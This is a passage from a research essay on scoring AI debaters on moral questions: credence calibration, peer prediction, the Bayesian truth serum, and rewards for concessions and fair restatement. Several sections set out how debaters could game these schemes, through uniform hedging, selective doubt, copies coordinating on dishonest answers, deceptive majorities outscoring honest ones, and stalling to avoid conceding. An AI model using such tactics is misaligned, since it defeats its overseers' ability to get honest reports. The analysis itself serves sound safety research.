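The debaters bet on whether they would win, and a debater can expect to win with a claim it doubts. But a developer can adapt the method to moral claims when a model debates a copy of itself. After the ventilator debate, the developer could privately ask A and B for their credence that the answer is yes. Both are the same model and have read the same transcript, so their answers should match. If A says 0.80 and B says 0.30, being assigned a side has moved at least one of them 0.25 or more from the answer the model should give.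 The developer shouldn't reward matching answers alone, because both copies would learn to say 0.5.

### How models express moral doubt

Newer models seem more decisive than people about contested dilemmas. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compared 22 models with 132 people on 20 dilemmas, and each model answered each dilemma 60 times. People were fairly evenly split on 60% of the dilemmas, with 30% to 70% choosing to break a moral rule. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models split their answers that evenly on at most 20% of them.

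A model that is 60% sure can reasonably give the same best guess every time, so consistent answers don't prove overconfidence. People who disagree with one another may also each feel certain. But MacAskill and colleagues argue that disagreement among equally thoughtful people is a reason for doubt, and the models' answers showed little sign of that doubt.

Models can also express doubt too uniformly. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), models could hand a decision to a person. On dilemmas about self-driving cars, they did so 68% to 100% of the time, and extra information made little difference for most models. That caution may be appropriate, but a model that hands over every dilemma doesn't show which ones are hardest.

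The prompt also affects how readily a model commits to a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models who was at fault in disputes from Reddit. Given only the dispute, with no instructions, a model declined to assign blame 21% of the time. When told to give both a verdict and an explanation, it declined 2% of the time or less. In a student's experiment, *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), more insistent prompts also drastically reduced hedging.

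van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a dispute from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. This suggests another test of stated confidence. If a debater says 0.95 about the ventilator but changes sides whenever the developer retells the case in the third person, its 0.95 is too high, whatever the right answer is.

Training on argument quality, which tends to penalise hedged defences, may make the problem worse. In the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the share of answers that gave hedged or indirect advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. When a larger model scored the same answers, the fall was smaller, at 10.6 points. The trained model used "must" and "should" much more often, but it also used "may" and "might" more often, so a developer who counted only hedging words would have missed the change.

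*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether their answers are accurate, and that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. A developer who wanted to measure confidence directly, rather than rely on what a model says, couldn't confirm that such a signal works for moral claims, because finding it requires questions with known answers.

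### How people respond to doubt

The closest evidence on how judges would treat a hedged moral argument comes from factual tasks. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI's answers. When only the wrong answers included hedges, people accepted 34% of them instead of 59%, and still accepted most of the right ones.

In another condition, the AI chose where to hedge, and 69% of its hedges fell on wrong answers. People's acceptance of the right answers it hedged fell from 87% to 49%, though none of the differences in this condition was statistically significant. Hedges seem to help when they fall on wrong answers, but on a moral question the developer can't check which answers are wrong.

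Stated confidence may also affect the verdict directly. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that models debating causal questions were more easily persuaded by more confident arguments. If AI judges respond the same way, an honest debater that states 60% confidence will lose to one that states 95%, and rewarding debaters for winning will discourage honesty about uncertainty. A developer could avoid this by collecting credences privately and scoring them separately from the verdict.

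Judges may lose some of their doubt too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people without AI advice declined to answer about a fifth of the time, while people who could ask for it declined about 1% of the time. The experiments didn't involve moral questions or debates, and an opposing debater might preserve some doubt. Still, a developer who wants honest verdicts should probably ask judges for a credence as well as a winner.

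### How debaters could game stated doubt

The easiest way to game the criterion is to say 0.5 about everything. On a question where the debater's real credence is 0.6, this adds 0.01 to its expected penalty. The developer can increase the added penalty by mixing in cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether the hospital may auction the ventilator, and treating the agreed answer as the outcome. If these make up a fifth of all cases and the debater's real credence in the agreed answer is 0.95, always saying 0.5 adds about 0.05 to the expected penalty on average. But a capable debater will learn to recognise the easy cases and hedge on the rest, where the developer has no outcome to score against.

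If developers instead asked judges whether a debater sounded suitably confident, debaters would learn to match each judge's taste, because some judges admire candour about uncertainty and others take it for weakness. Current models already seem prone to this on moral questions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) compares how readily models give in to pressure towards and away from the answer a benchmark counts as right. On factual questions, they gave in more readily to pressure towards that answer, with a ratio of 1.58. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, so the direction of the pressure made little difference. A debater facing a judge who likes certainty could therefore express certainty in whichever answer the judge prefers.

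A subtler method is to express doubt only where it doesn't weaken the debater's case. A might admit that it isn't sure how the family feels, or whether the hospital could have ordered more machines, and then state flatly that saving lives has to come first. A seems candid to the judge, even though it has expressed no doubt about the premise that decides the case.

To prevent this, the developer can let B choose which premises A must give a credence for. B would choose the one about saving lives. If A says 0.95, the developer can't show that this is too high, but it can rerun the debate with the sides swapped and ask the same model the same question. If the model says 0.50 when defending the patient on the ventilator, its 0.95 depended on the side it was arguing.

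## Scoring moral claims against what other people report

When debater A gives a credence of 0.95 to the premise that saving lives has to come first, the developer has no outcome to score it against. Economists face the same problem when they ask people about side effects that only the patient can feel, or about events too distant for anyone now alive to check the forecast. One solution is peer prediction, which needs no answer key because it scores a report by how well it helps predict what others report. In the ventilator debate, the others could be judges who read the same transcript or models that answered the same question.

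The scoring is meant to reward honesty. If judges can't expect to score higher by misreporting their views, the developer learns what they really think, even when it is unpopular or embarrassing. This doesn't show whether their views are a good guide to the right answer.

### From matching answers to predicting them

The simplest scheme pays people when their answers match. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same label. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes and explains that this one rewards people for giving the answer they expect from others, even when it differs from their own. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx has a better chance of scoring by typing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.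 Similarly, a judge with an unusual view about ventilators has a better chance of being paid for reporting the popular one.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005 to fix this. Their scheme turns each answer into a forecast of what another person will say, and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Suppose all the judges think there are two equally likely possibilities: either 60% of judges favour yes, or only 20% do. A judge who favours yes should treat their own opinion as a little evidence for the first possibility. By Bayes' rule, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.75, so the chance that another judge favours yes is

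0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50.

For a judge who favours no, the same calculation gives 0.33.

The judges only have to say yes or no. The developer enters a forecast of the chance that another judge says yes, using 0.50 for anyone who says yes and 0.33 for anyone who says no, then applies the Brier penalty using that other judge's answer. If the other judge is honest, each judge expects a lower penalty for being honest too. A judge who favours yes expects 0.25 for saying yes and 0.28 for saying no. A judge who favours no expects 0.22 for saying no and 0.25 for saying yes.

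But the developer has to know the judges' starting beliefs to calculate the forecasts. The judges can also reduce their penalties by all saying no, whatever they think. The forecast is then always 0.33, the other judge always says no, and everyone's penalty is only 0.11. Lehmann describes an experiment where people played a simple game of this kind many times. They soon learned to coordinate on dishonest answers that paid more, and they reported less honestly than people who received a flat fee.

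### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks people for their forecasts, so the developer doesn't have to know them. Each judge answers two questions:

1. May the hospital take the ventilator?
2. What percentage of judges will say yes?

The score rewards judges for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted, and for predicting the group's answers well. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the formula. A judge who gives answer *k* receives

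ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ).

Here *x*ₖ is the share of judges who gave answer *k*, and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that the judges predicted for it. The first part, the information score, is positive if the answer is more common than predicted. In the second part, the prediction score, *p*ⱼ is this judge's own prediction for answer *j*. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other scores less. The weight α sets how much the prediction score counts.

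Suppose 40% of judges say yes, but everyone predicted 25%. With α = 1, the scores are:

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 25% | ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| No | 60% | 75% | ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.28 |

The less popular answer scores better because the judges underestimated it.

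To see why this encourages honesty, return to the judges who think that either 60% or 20% of them favour yes. Judges who favour yes predict 50%, and judges who favour no predict 33%. People on each side therefore think that the others underestimate how common their own opinion is. In a large group of honest judges, the information scores would be:

| Answer | If 60% favour yes | If 20% favour yes |
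|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 |

A judge who favours yes gives the first possibility a probability of 0.75, so they expect a score of 0.11 for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no. A judge who favours no gives it a probability of one third, so they expect 0.05 for saying no and −0.28 for saying yes.

### Honest answers and true answers

Prelec proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no judge can expect to score higher by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a very large group whose members start with the same beliefs and update them correctly. It also assumes that two members draw the same conclusion about everyone else from their own opinions if and only if they hold the same opinion.

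The theorem does not prove that the highest-scoring answer is true. Suppose 30% of judges say that hospitals should put members of one religion first, and everyone predicted that only 5% would. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79, far more than "yes" scored in the ventilator case, because the prejudice was more common than anyone predicted.

Some related methods do try to recover the truth from a crowd. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, start from the result that most people in a crowd can favour the wrong answer, even if the crowd is infinitely large and everyone reasons correctly from independent evidence. In their method, people report their own credences, and some of them also predict the average.

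Suppose one judge has a credence of 0.8 in yes and predicts an average of 0.41, while another has a credence of 0.3 and predicts 0.31. Let *a* be the average credence in yes that people would have if yes were right, and *b* the average if no were right. Then

0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.41 and 0.3*a* + 0.7*b* = 0.31,

which gives *a* = 0.45 and *b* = 0.25. If the actual average is 0.44, the method chooses yes, even though the average judge leans towards no.

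In an experiment on forecasting the prices of digital collectibles, this method beat majority voting and an earlier method that Prelec helped develop. But it assumes that there is a true answer and that average opinion depends on which answer is true. A collectible's price is related to things buyers can observe, but it is much less clear how the moral truth about ventilators would affect anyone's opinion. If judges took their views from their parents and colleagues, and would have held the same views whichever answer was right, then *a* and *b* are equal and the method gives no way to choose between the answers. Someone who thinks that moral intuition responds to moral truth can expect *a* and *b* to differ, but the developer would have to assume this and couldn't test it.

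### Communities with different expectations

Peer prediction and the truth serum both rely on a common prior, which means that all judges would make the same forecast about the group if they set their own opinions aside. Moral communities are unlikely to meet this condition, because people discuss ethics mostly with their families, colleagues and congregations, and so base their forecasts on very different groups.

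Suppose half the judges come from a community where 70% say yes, and half from one where 10% do. Overall, 40% say yes. Each community expects everyone to answer as its own members do, so half the judges predict 70% and half predict 10%. The ordinary average of those predictions is 40%, which is correct. But the geometric mean is 26.5% for yes and 52.0% for no, so a yes answer scores ln(0.400/0.265) = 0.41 and a no answer scores ln(0.600/0.520) = 0.14.

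Every judge would therefore gain 0.27 by saying yes, whatever they think about ventilators. This happens because the two communities' predictions differ by a factor of seven for yes and only three for no. Few human judges would work this out, but a model trained on the scores could learn to say yes without doing so.

The developer could score each community separately. In the first community, 70% say yes and everyone predicted 70%, so neither answer gains or loses. But the developer would then have to decide who belongs to which community, and many people belong to several. Each community would also have to be large enough for the theorem to be a reasonable guide.

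Lehmann points out that the truth serum makes it easy to check whether people share a prior, because they report their predictions. No study has reported running this check, and public datasets suggest that people's priors often differ a lot.

Opinions within a community may not be independent either. Chen and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit a political question if everyone relies on the same few news sources. Similarly, if a hundred judges all learned medical ethics from one teacher, their agreement is not much stronger evidence than the teacher's opinion alone.

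### Whether people answer more honestly

Few people would understand the truth serum's formula, so Prelec suggested simply telling them that honest answers earn the most. Most experiments have done this. As Lehmann argues, these experiments mainly test the effect of the announcement and provide little evidence about the formula.

Telling people that the truth serum will score them often brings their hypothetical answers closer to what people do with real money. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked only what they would donate said 77%. Among people told that the truth serum would score them, the figure was 47%. The effect was smaller in another experiment, on voting to fund public goods. There, 81% said they would vote for a donation, but 40% did so when real money was involved. The announcement lowered the hypothetical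 figure to 66%.

Those experiments could compare what people said with what others did when it cost them money, but no such comparison exists for moral opinions. Schoenegger and Verheyen tried the method on seven statements from philosophy in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, including statements about moral responsibility and whether torture is permissible. The study had 706 participants in four groups. Answers from the 170 people in the truth serum group did not differ significantly from those of the 178 in the control group on any statement.

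An earlier study by Schoenegger found differences on four of the same seven statements. The new study wasn't large enough to rule out small effects, and the difference on a statement about modesty missed the significance threshold by less than 0.00001. But even a clear difference would not have shown which group was more honest, because nobody knows what the participants privately thought about torture.

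None of these experiments scored a debate. The participants on torture answered a short survey, without two capable debaters trying to persuade them first.

### Rewarding models for helping to predict other models

Models can respond to a scoring formula without understanding it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) adapted peer prediction to train models.

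Several models, called participants, answer the same question. The algorithm takes each participant in turn as the source and another as the target. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source earns

ln *P*(target's answer | source's answer) − ln *P*(target's answer),

added up over all targets and experts. If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.05, for example, it earns ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.92. The expert only has to predict what another model will write, so it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

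Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about this. If participants and experts share a prior, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The other theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes that participants' and experts' priors all come from the same population, and shows that honesty is then nearly an equilibrium if there are enough of both. The number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

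(16(*I* + *L*)/ε) × ln((*I* + *L*)/ε + *K*/δ).

Here ε is the most anyone could expect to gain by lying, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and *K* is the number of possible answers. *I* limits how much someone can learn about one answer from another, and *L* limits how far apart the priors can be.

For the two communities that expect 70% and 10% to say yes, *L* is at least ln 7 = 1.95. Even if *I* were zero, keeping the gain from lying to at most 0.1, with a 5% chance of failure, would take about 1,270 participants and the same number of experts. The guarantee is conservative, so much smaller groups may work in practice. But a panel of any size drawn from only one of the communities wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions.

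Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, using scores from an expert model with only 135 million parameters. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on quality ratings from an AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

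Peer prediction also became more resistant to deception as the size gap between the participants and the expert grew. AI judges that rated quality directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, but a weaker one has to rely on the witness, so a misleading witness does more damage to the weaker juror's predictions and receives a larger penalty.

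This is encouraging for debate, where the judge may be much less capable than the debaters. But the questions in these experiments had known answers, which the researchers hid during training and used afterwards to check that accuracy had improved. A developer can't do that check for the ventilator question.

The results were also much weaker on subjects closer to ethics. The correlation between models' average scores and their average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method resists deception better in the sciences because priors differ less there.

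The choice of expert also matters. For single answers, scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert correlated with correctness at 0.19, while scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert correlated at −0.16. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing possible experts on questions with known answers. For a moral debate, the developer would have to hope that an expert that does well on physics also does well on ethics.

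### The truth serum against flattery

In August 2026, Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum itself as a reward to reduce a 3-billion-parameter model's tendency to agree with users. They gave the model a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion, and sampled 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". These responses served as the group, so the training needed no correct answers.

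After training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 4% of test questions, down from 23%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. However, the test had only 100 questions, and the method made little difference on such questions for three of four other models. The theory also doesn't explain why rewarding the predictions alone worked nearly as well as rewarding the full score. The benefit may therefore not come mainly from favouring surprisingly common answers.

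A similar reward might help with debaters that choose whichever side the judge prefers. But all 64 responses come from one model, so the reward favours what that model already tends to believe. Mytsyk and colleagues say that their results "say nothing about correctness", and that the same reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. If a model is wrong about ventilators, this training could make it stick to its mistake more firmly when a judge objects.

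### Measuring shared information

Another approach is to test whether two texts contain information from the same source. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025), an AI critic sees pairs of responses and guesses whether both are about the same document. The score is the share of matched pairs it recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it recognises, minus 1. If it recognises 90% of the matched pairs and 80% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.70.

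The method relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a model changes its report without learning anything new about the source, for example by leaving things out or making them up, the report can't become more informative about what others say about the source, and it may become less so.

Robertson and Koyejo tested this method on translations, summaries and peer reviews of scientific papers, using some models that did the task faithfully and others that distorted it or made little effort. For translations and summaries, the method had a 70% to 77% chance of ranking a pair of faithful texts above a pair with one unfaithful text. For peer reviews, which involve more evaluation, the chance was only 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. After superficial changes to some of the summaries, such as altered capital letters, the method's chance was still at least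 71%, while the chance for an AI judge of quality that could see the source fell to between 54% and 67%.

In the ventilator debate, the method could test how faithfully A and B summarise the hospital record, since both summaries have the same source. Their moral arguments have no such shared source. Two people's answers about promises to patients may differ greatly even when both think honestly, and will be very similar if both repeat the same slogan.

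### Scoring the judges or scoring the debaters

The easiest way to use the truth serum in a debate would be to base judges' pay on it. After reading the transcript, each judge would privately answer yes or no and predict the other judges' answers. The developer would score these responses with the truth serum to set the judges' pay, and would still reward the debaters according to the judges' verdicts. A judge who favours taking the ventilator but is afraid of sounding callous would then have a reason to answer truthfully.

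This wouldn't protect judges from tricks, because if A has misled a judge into saying yes, the judge's honest answer is yes. It would also need many judges for each debate. Lehmann notes that someone who predicts that 1 person in 16 will agree can't be right in a group of fewer than 16, although later versions of the truth serum work with as few as two people. The original version also needs fixed categories, so a judge with a credence of 0.55 would have to say yes or choose a range.

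The developer could instead give the debaters the information scores for their sides. If 40% of judges said yes and the prediction was 25%, A would receive 0.47 and B would receive −0.22. Rewarding them by vote share would give A 0.40 and B 0.60, so the choice of score changes the winner. The developer could defend A's win on the grounds that A persuaded more judges than predicted. But Prelec's theorem doesn't cover this use of the score, because it is about people who report their own opinions, and A is arguing for an assigned side to the people whose answers determine its score.

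A can influence the judges' predictions as well as their answers. For instance, it could tell every judge that few people have the courage to admit that the machine should go to the other patient. If this lowers the average prediction from 25% to 15% without changing any votes, A's score rises from 0.47 to 0.98. The developer can prevent this by collecting the predictions before the debate.

A third option is to score the speeches with the method of Qiu and colleagues. The developer would ask people who haven't read the debate to write down their own view of the ventilator case, with reasons. A and B would each score higher if their speech helped an expert model predict what these people wrote. This would reward debaters for raising considerations that other people also find important, whichever side those people take. But a speech that only listed common opinions, without making any argument,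 might score best.

### Coordinated answers

Copies of one model can coordinate without communicating, because training changes them all in the same way. They gain nothing under the truth serum once every copy gives the same answer and predicts that the others will too. Before then, they can gain while their predictions lag behind their answers, because the answer they are moving towards is more common than predicted and so earns a positive score. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only the information score, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything.

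They also show that, on a yes-or-no question, a group whose members all report the opposite of what they believe would score as well as an honest group. Training is unlikely to reach that state from a model that starts out mostly honest, because a mixture of honest and reversed answers scores worse than all-honest or all-reversed answers.

A majority can also outscore an honest minority. In tests by Qiu and colleagues with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when two or three of the four were deceptive. This happened less with a much smaller expert, though its results were mixed when three were deceptive. On a moral question, a majority could outscore the minority without deceiving anyone. If most participants sincerely share a prejudice, their answers will help predict one another just as well.

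### Agreement on something easier

Participants can also agree by answering an easier question than the one they were asked. When the judges think that either 60% or 20% of them favour yes, one judge's honest answer only weakly predicts another's, and it earns about 0.014 on average for each comparison under the scoring formula of Qiu and colleagues. If every judge instead votes for whichever side wrote more, and each side is equally likely to have done so, each vote predicts every other vote perfectly. It then earns ln 2, or about 0.69, for each comparison, which is about fifty times as much, even though no judge has considered the ventilator question.

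The theorem that no equilibrium beats honesty doesn't cover this, because it assumes that participants have no information except their own opinions. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge a similar gap in their method. A model could add as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not, and its text would share more information with other texts about the same source.

The developer can remove the benefit of a shared signal by showing it to the expert from the start. An expert that knows which side wrote more can already use length to predict the votes before seeing anyone's answer, so an answer based on length gives it no new information. This also works for speaking order and other signals the developer thinks of, but it would be harder for a shared impression that one side sounded kinder.

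### A correct view that nobody else holds

The truth serum treats minority views better than a scheme that rewards matching answers. If 2% of judges hold a view and everyone predicted 1%, each of those judges receives an information score of ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.69. But a view that is rarer than predicted gets a negative score. Suppose the developer adds a third option, that the hospital should hold a lottery between the two patients, and everyone predicts that 2% of judges will choose it. If only 1 judge in 200 does, that judge receives ln(0.005/0.02) = −1.39, even if the lottery is the right answer.

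The incentive to be honest may also fail for this judge, because it depends on people treating their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who favours the lottery because of an argument they have just invented has no reason to think others share their view. They can expect a lower score for reporting it than for saying yes or no.

Qiu and colleagues have a partial reply. They expect a better-informed answer to help predict less informed ones. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, and an early opponent of slavery could probably have predicted how the neighbours would defend it. But the expert model has to predict the neighbours' defence from what that opponent wrote, and an essay that repeated the defence would be more useful.

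In a debate, a debater could present the new argument to all the judges. If the developer had collected predictions beforehand, those predictions would underestimate how many judges the argument persuaded. The argument would then earn a high score, but so would a new trick that persuaded as many judges.

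## Rewarding concessions and fair statements of the other side

Suppose debater A notices a weakness in its own case that debater B hasn't mentioned. The hospital never warned the patient on the ventilator that it might take the machine back. The judge would want to know this, but A has little reason to bring it up if its reward depends on winning.

A developer could also reward debaters for candour and fairness. A debater makes a concession when it admits that a point against its own side is correct. It shows charity when it gives its opponent's words the most reasonable reading they allow, and it steelmans the opposing view when it states that view in its strongest form, even if the opponent put it badly. The hope is that debaters trained this way will respond to reasons, and that the judge will see where each case is weak.

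### What a concession costs

Suppose the judge's credence in yes is 0.70 and would fall to 0.60 if A admitted that the patient had no warning. Under a verdict reward, A would lose 0.10 and B would gain 0.10.

Keeping quiet is risky too, because if B exposes the weakness, the judge may trust A less and end at 0.55. If the chance of that is *p*, keeping quiet gives A an expected 0.70 − 0.15*p*, so conceding is the better strategy only if *p* is above two thirds. Zero-sum scoring therefore encourages A to admit weaknesses that B will probably expose anyway and to hide the ones B will probably miss.

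A bonus above 0.10 would make this concession worthwhile for A. But if every concession gets the same bonus, A does better by admitting something trivial, such as that the first patient's family will be upset, which might lower the judge's credence by only 0.01.

| A's concession | Cost to A | Net gain with a flat bonus of 0.12 | Net gain if the developer refunds the cost and adds 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
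| The patient had no warning | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The family will be upset | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

With the flat bonus, ten trivial admissions would earn A 1.10, which is more than it could get for winning the debate. The refund removes the advantage of trivial admissions over serious ones, though the developer would still have to limit how many it refunds. To estimate how much A loses by making a concession, the developer can compare judges who read the transcript with and without it, as with the story of the waiting mother. Measuring a loss as small as 0.01 could take thousands of human judges, so the estimates would often be rough.

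A refund also means that a debater loses nothing by making a false admission. A could admit that the first patient has a 50% chance of surviving, when the hospital record lists 10%, and still receive its 0.02. The developer should therefore give the refund only for correct admissions. To check a moral admission, the developer can ask people who favour taking the ventilator whether the lack of warning counts against doing so. If they think it does, their agreement is better evidence than B's, because it goes against their own view.

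### Admissions that help the debater

Some admissions need no bonus because they are persuasive. In a 1999 review of experiments, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raise an opposing argument and refute it tend to persuade more than messages that ignore it, while those that raise it and leave it unanswered tend to persuade less. If the same is true of AI debates, training on verdicts will teach debaters to mention objections they can refute. The developer should reserve the bonus for objections that the debater raises and leaves unanswered.

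A debater can also plan a concession in advance. A could claim that the waiting patient is certain to survive, let B object, and then admit that the chance is 70%. A seems open to correction, but it has only given up a claim it never believed. The simplest remedy is for judges to give no credit when a debater withdraws its own exaggeration.

Models may also concede because of how B words an objection. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political topics. Replacing one side's preferred terms with the other's moved their stances by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and changing the premise built into the question moved them by 1.14 points. The change of terms alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models.

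A might therefore concede when B says "abandoning a patient" but not when B says "reassigning a machine". The developer can test this by giving A the same objection in both wordings, along with an objection that sounds equally firm but has no content. If A concedes to the empty objection about as often as to the real one, the judge can learn little about B's argument from A's concessions.

### Why researchers told debaters not to concede

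Khan and colleagues treated concessions as a fault. In their debates about stories, the debater with the wrong answer often conceded, which they called a "self-defeating bias". To reduce it, they chose wrong answers that were plausible enough to defend and told debaters not to concede. When they made a small change to the wording of the prompt for a single adviser, concessions affected an extra 3% of questions.

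If a debater conceded every time it had the wrong answer, judges would always be right, but only because the model already knew the answer. Debate would then be useless for questions the model couldn't answer alone.

The same reasoning applies if A says in its first turn that it can't defend taking the ventilator. The judge learns which side the model prefers, but not why. In self-play, the model's existing moral view would then decide the debate.

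It applies much less to concessions on single points. A can admit that the patient had no warning and still argue that saving a life matters more. A ban on all concessions would train A to dispute points it can't answer, and the judge would have to work out alone which of B's points A had failed to rebut. A better rule for moral debates would let debaters concede individual points but require them to keep defending their side. After the debate, the developer could privately ask each debater whether it still thinks its case is defensible.

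### When withdrawing a claim is fair

In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe treat an assertion as a commitment that the speaker may have to defend. Speakers must be able to withdraw commitments to correct mistakes, but if they could withdraw anything without consequence, an opponent could never hold them to a claim. Walton and Krabbe therefore allow withdrawals in ordinary persuasion, but a speaker who withdraws a claim must also withdraw enough other commitments that the remaining ones no longer imply it.

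Suppose A says that only the chance of survival should decide who gets a ventilator. B asks whether a hospital should move a machine from a patient with a 70% chance to one with a 71% chance. A can fairly reply that it was wrong to say "only", because small differences shouldn't count. It then has to defend its conclusion from this weaker principle. A evades its commitment if it relies on "only" again in its next speech, or pretends it never said it.

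Giovannelli and Kent (2026), *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, includes a harder case, a debate about free will. (A defeasible question is one where better reasoning could defeat any position.) One model claimed that moral responsibility implies free will. Its opponent replied that people hold corporations responsible even if they think everything corporations do is determined. The first model answered that it had meant only the kind of responsibility that makes someone deserve blame.

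An AI adjudicator ruled against the model for shifting the goalposts. Giovannelli and Kent think that the model was right to narrow its claim but that the objection to the original claim still stands. The model could have avoided the problem by conceding that objection before making the narrower claim. Models often seem to skip this step, as Henselmans and colleagues found when they questioned models about their verdicts.

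### Keeping a record of changed positions

Giovannelli and Kent's system, CHAL, makes withdrawals easier to check. Each debater keeps a structured list of its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and gives each item a strength from 0 to 1. No claim can be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. When an opponent challenges an item, the debater must refute the challenge, concede or defer, and the adjudicator then rules on the exchange.

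A debater that loses an exchange has to weaken some part of its position and record the objection as one it hasn't fully answered. The system logs each change. When a debater withdraws a claim, the system sets that claim's strength to zero and recalculates the strength of any claims that depended on it. In the ventilator debate, the judge could see when A dropped the word "only" and whether A had adjusted the rest of its case.

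By default, CHAL calculates the strength of a debater's position as the average strength of its *n* remaining claims, multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1). Suppose A has three claims with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Its position has a strength of 0.70 × 3/4 = 0.525. If B's objection reduces the weakest claim to 0.3, the position falls to 0.45. If A then withdraws that claim, the position rises to 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.50.

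With this formula, withdrawing a claim helps if the claim is weaker than the position as a whole and no other claim depends on it. So a debater that wanted a strong position would have reason to give up badly damaged claims.

But CHAL also has a performance score, which creates the opposite incentive. A defender gets −1 if the adjudicator upholds the objection, +1 if its rebuttal succeeds, and +0.25 if the exchange is unresolved. A debater that concedes will presumably get −1, so it would score higher by giving a vague reply that leaves the exchange unresolved.

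Stalling could be especially rewarding in moral debates. In the arguments about free will, 7.8% of exchanges ended unresolved when the adjudicator scored only logic, compared with 73.2% when it scored only ethics, mainly because the debaters seldom disagreed about ethics directly. Giovannelli and Kent used the performance score to compare debaters, not to train them. A developer who wanted to reward concessions could keep CHAL's record and leave out the performance score.

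### Passing for a supporter of the other side

Fair statements of the other side need a different test. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that a debater should restate an opponent's position so well that the opponent replies, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". A reader's comment on Econlib (2011) describes debates at the Long Now Foundation in which each speaker had to restate the other's position to the other's satisfaction.

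In an AI debate, B would have a reason to reject any summary A gives of B's speech. To measure charity, the developer can instead show the speech and A's summary to people who share B's view but have no stake in the score. A's charity score is the share of them who accept the summary as fair.

To test steelmanning, the developer can use the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed on Econlib (2011). In his procedure, quoted on the blog Noahpinion (2014), an imitator joins five real holders of a view in a chat room. Other holders of the view question all six for an hour, then vote on who the imitator is. If the voters can't tell, about one in six will pick the imitator. In the ventilator case, A would have to pass as someone who thinks the hospital must leave the machine where it is.

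People often do well on easier versions of this test. Brand and colleagues had 600 people give reasons for and against their own position on veganism, COVID-19 vaccines or Brexit. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people who really held the view agreed with it at least as much as with reasons from their own side. According to Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, between 54% and 71% of imitations passed. The researchers had removed sarcasm and insults before the ratings, which probably helped the imitations pass.

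Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a similar result. In that study, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and about half were pretending. The 746 readers did no better than chance at spotting the pretenders, even in their own party. A statistical model was right about 70% of the time, so the real and fake statements did differ. GPT-4 was even more likely than the human readers to believe a statement was real.

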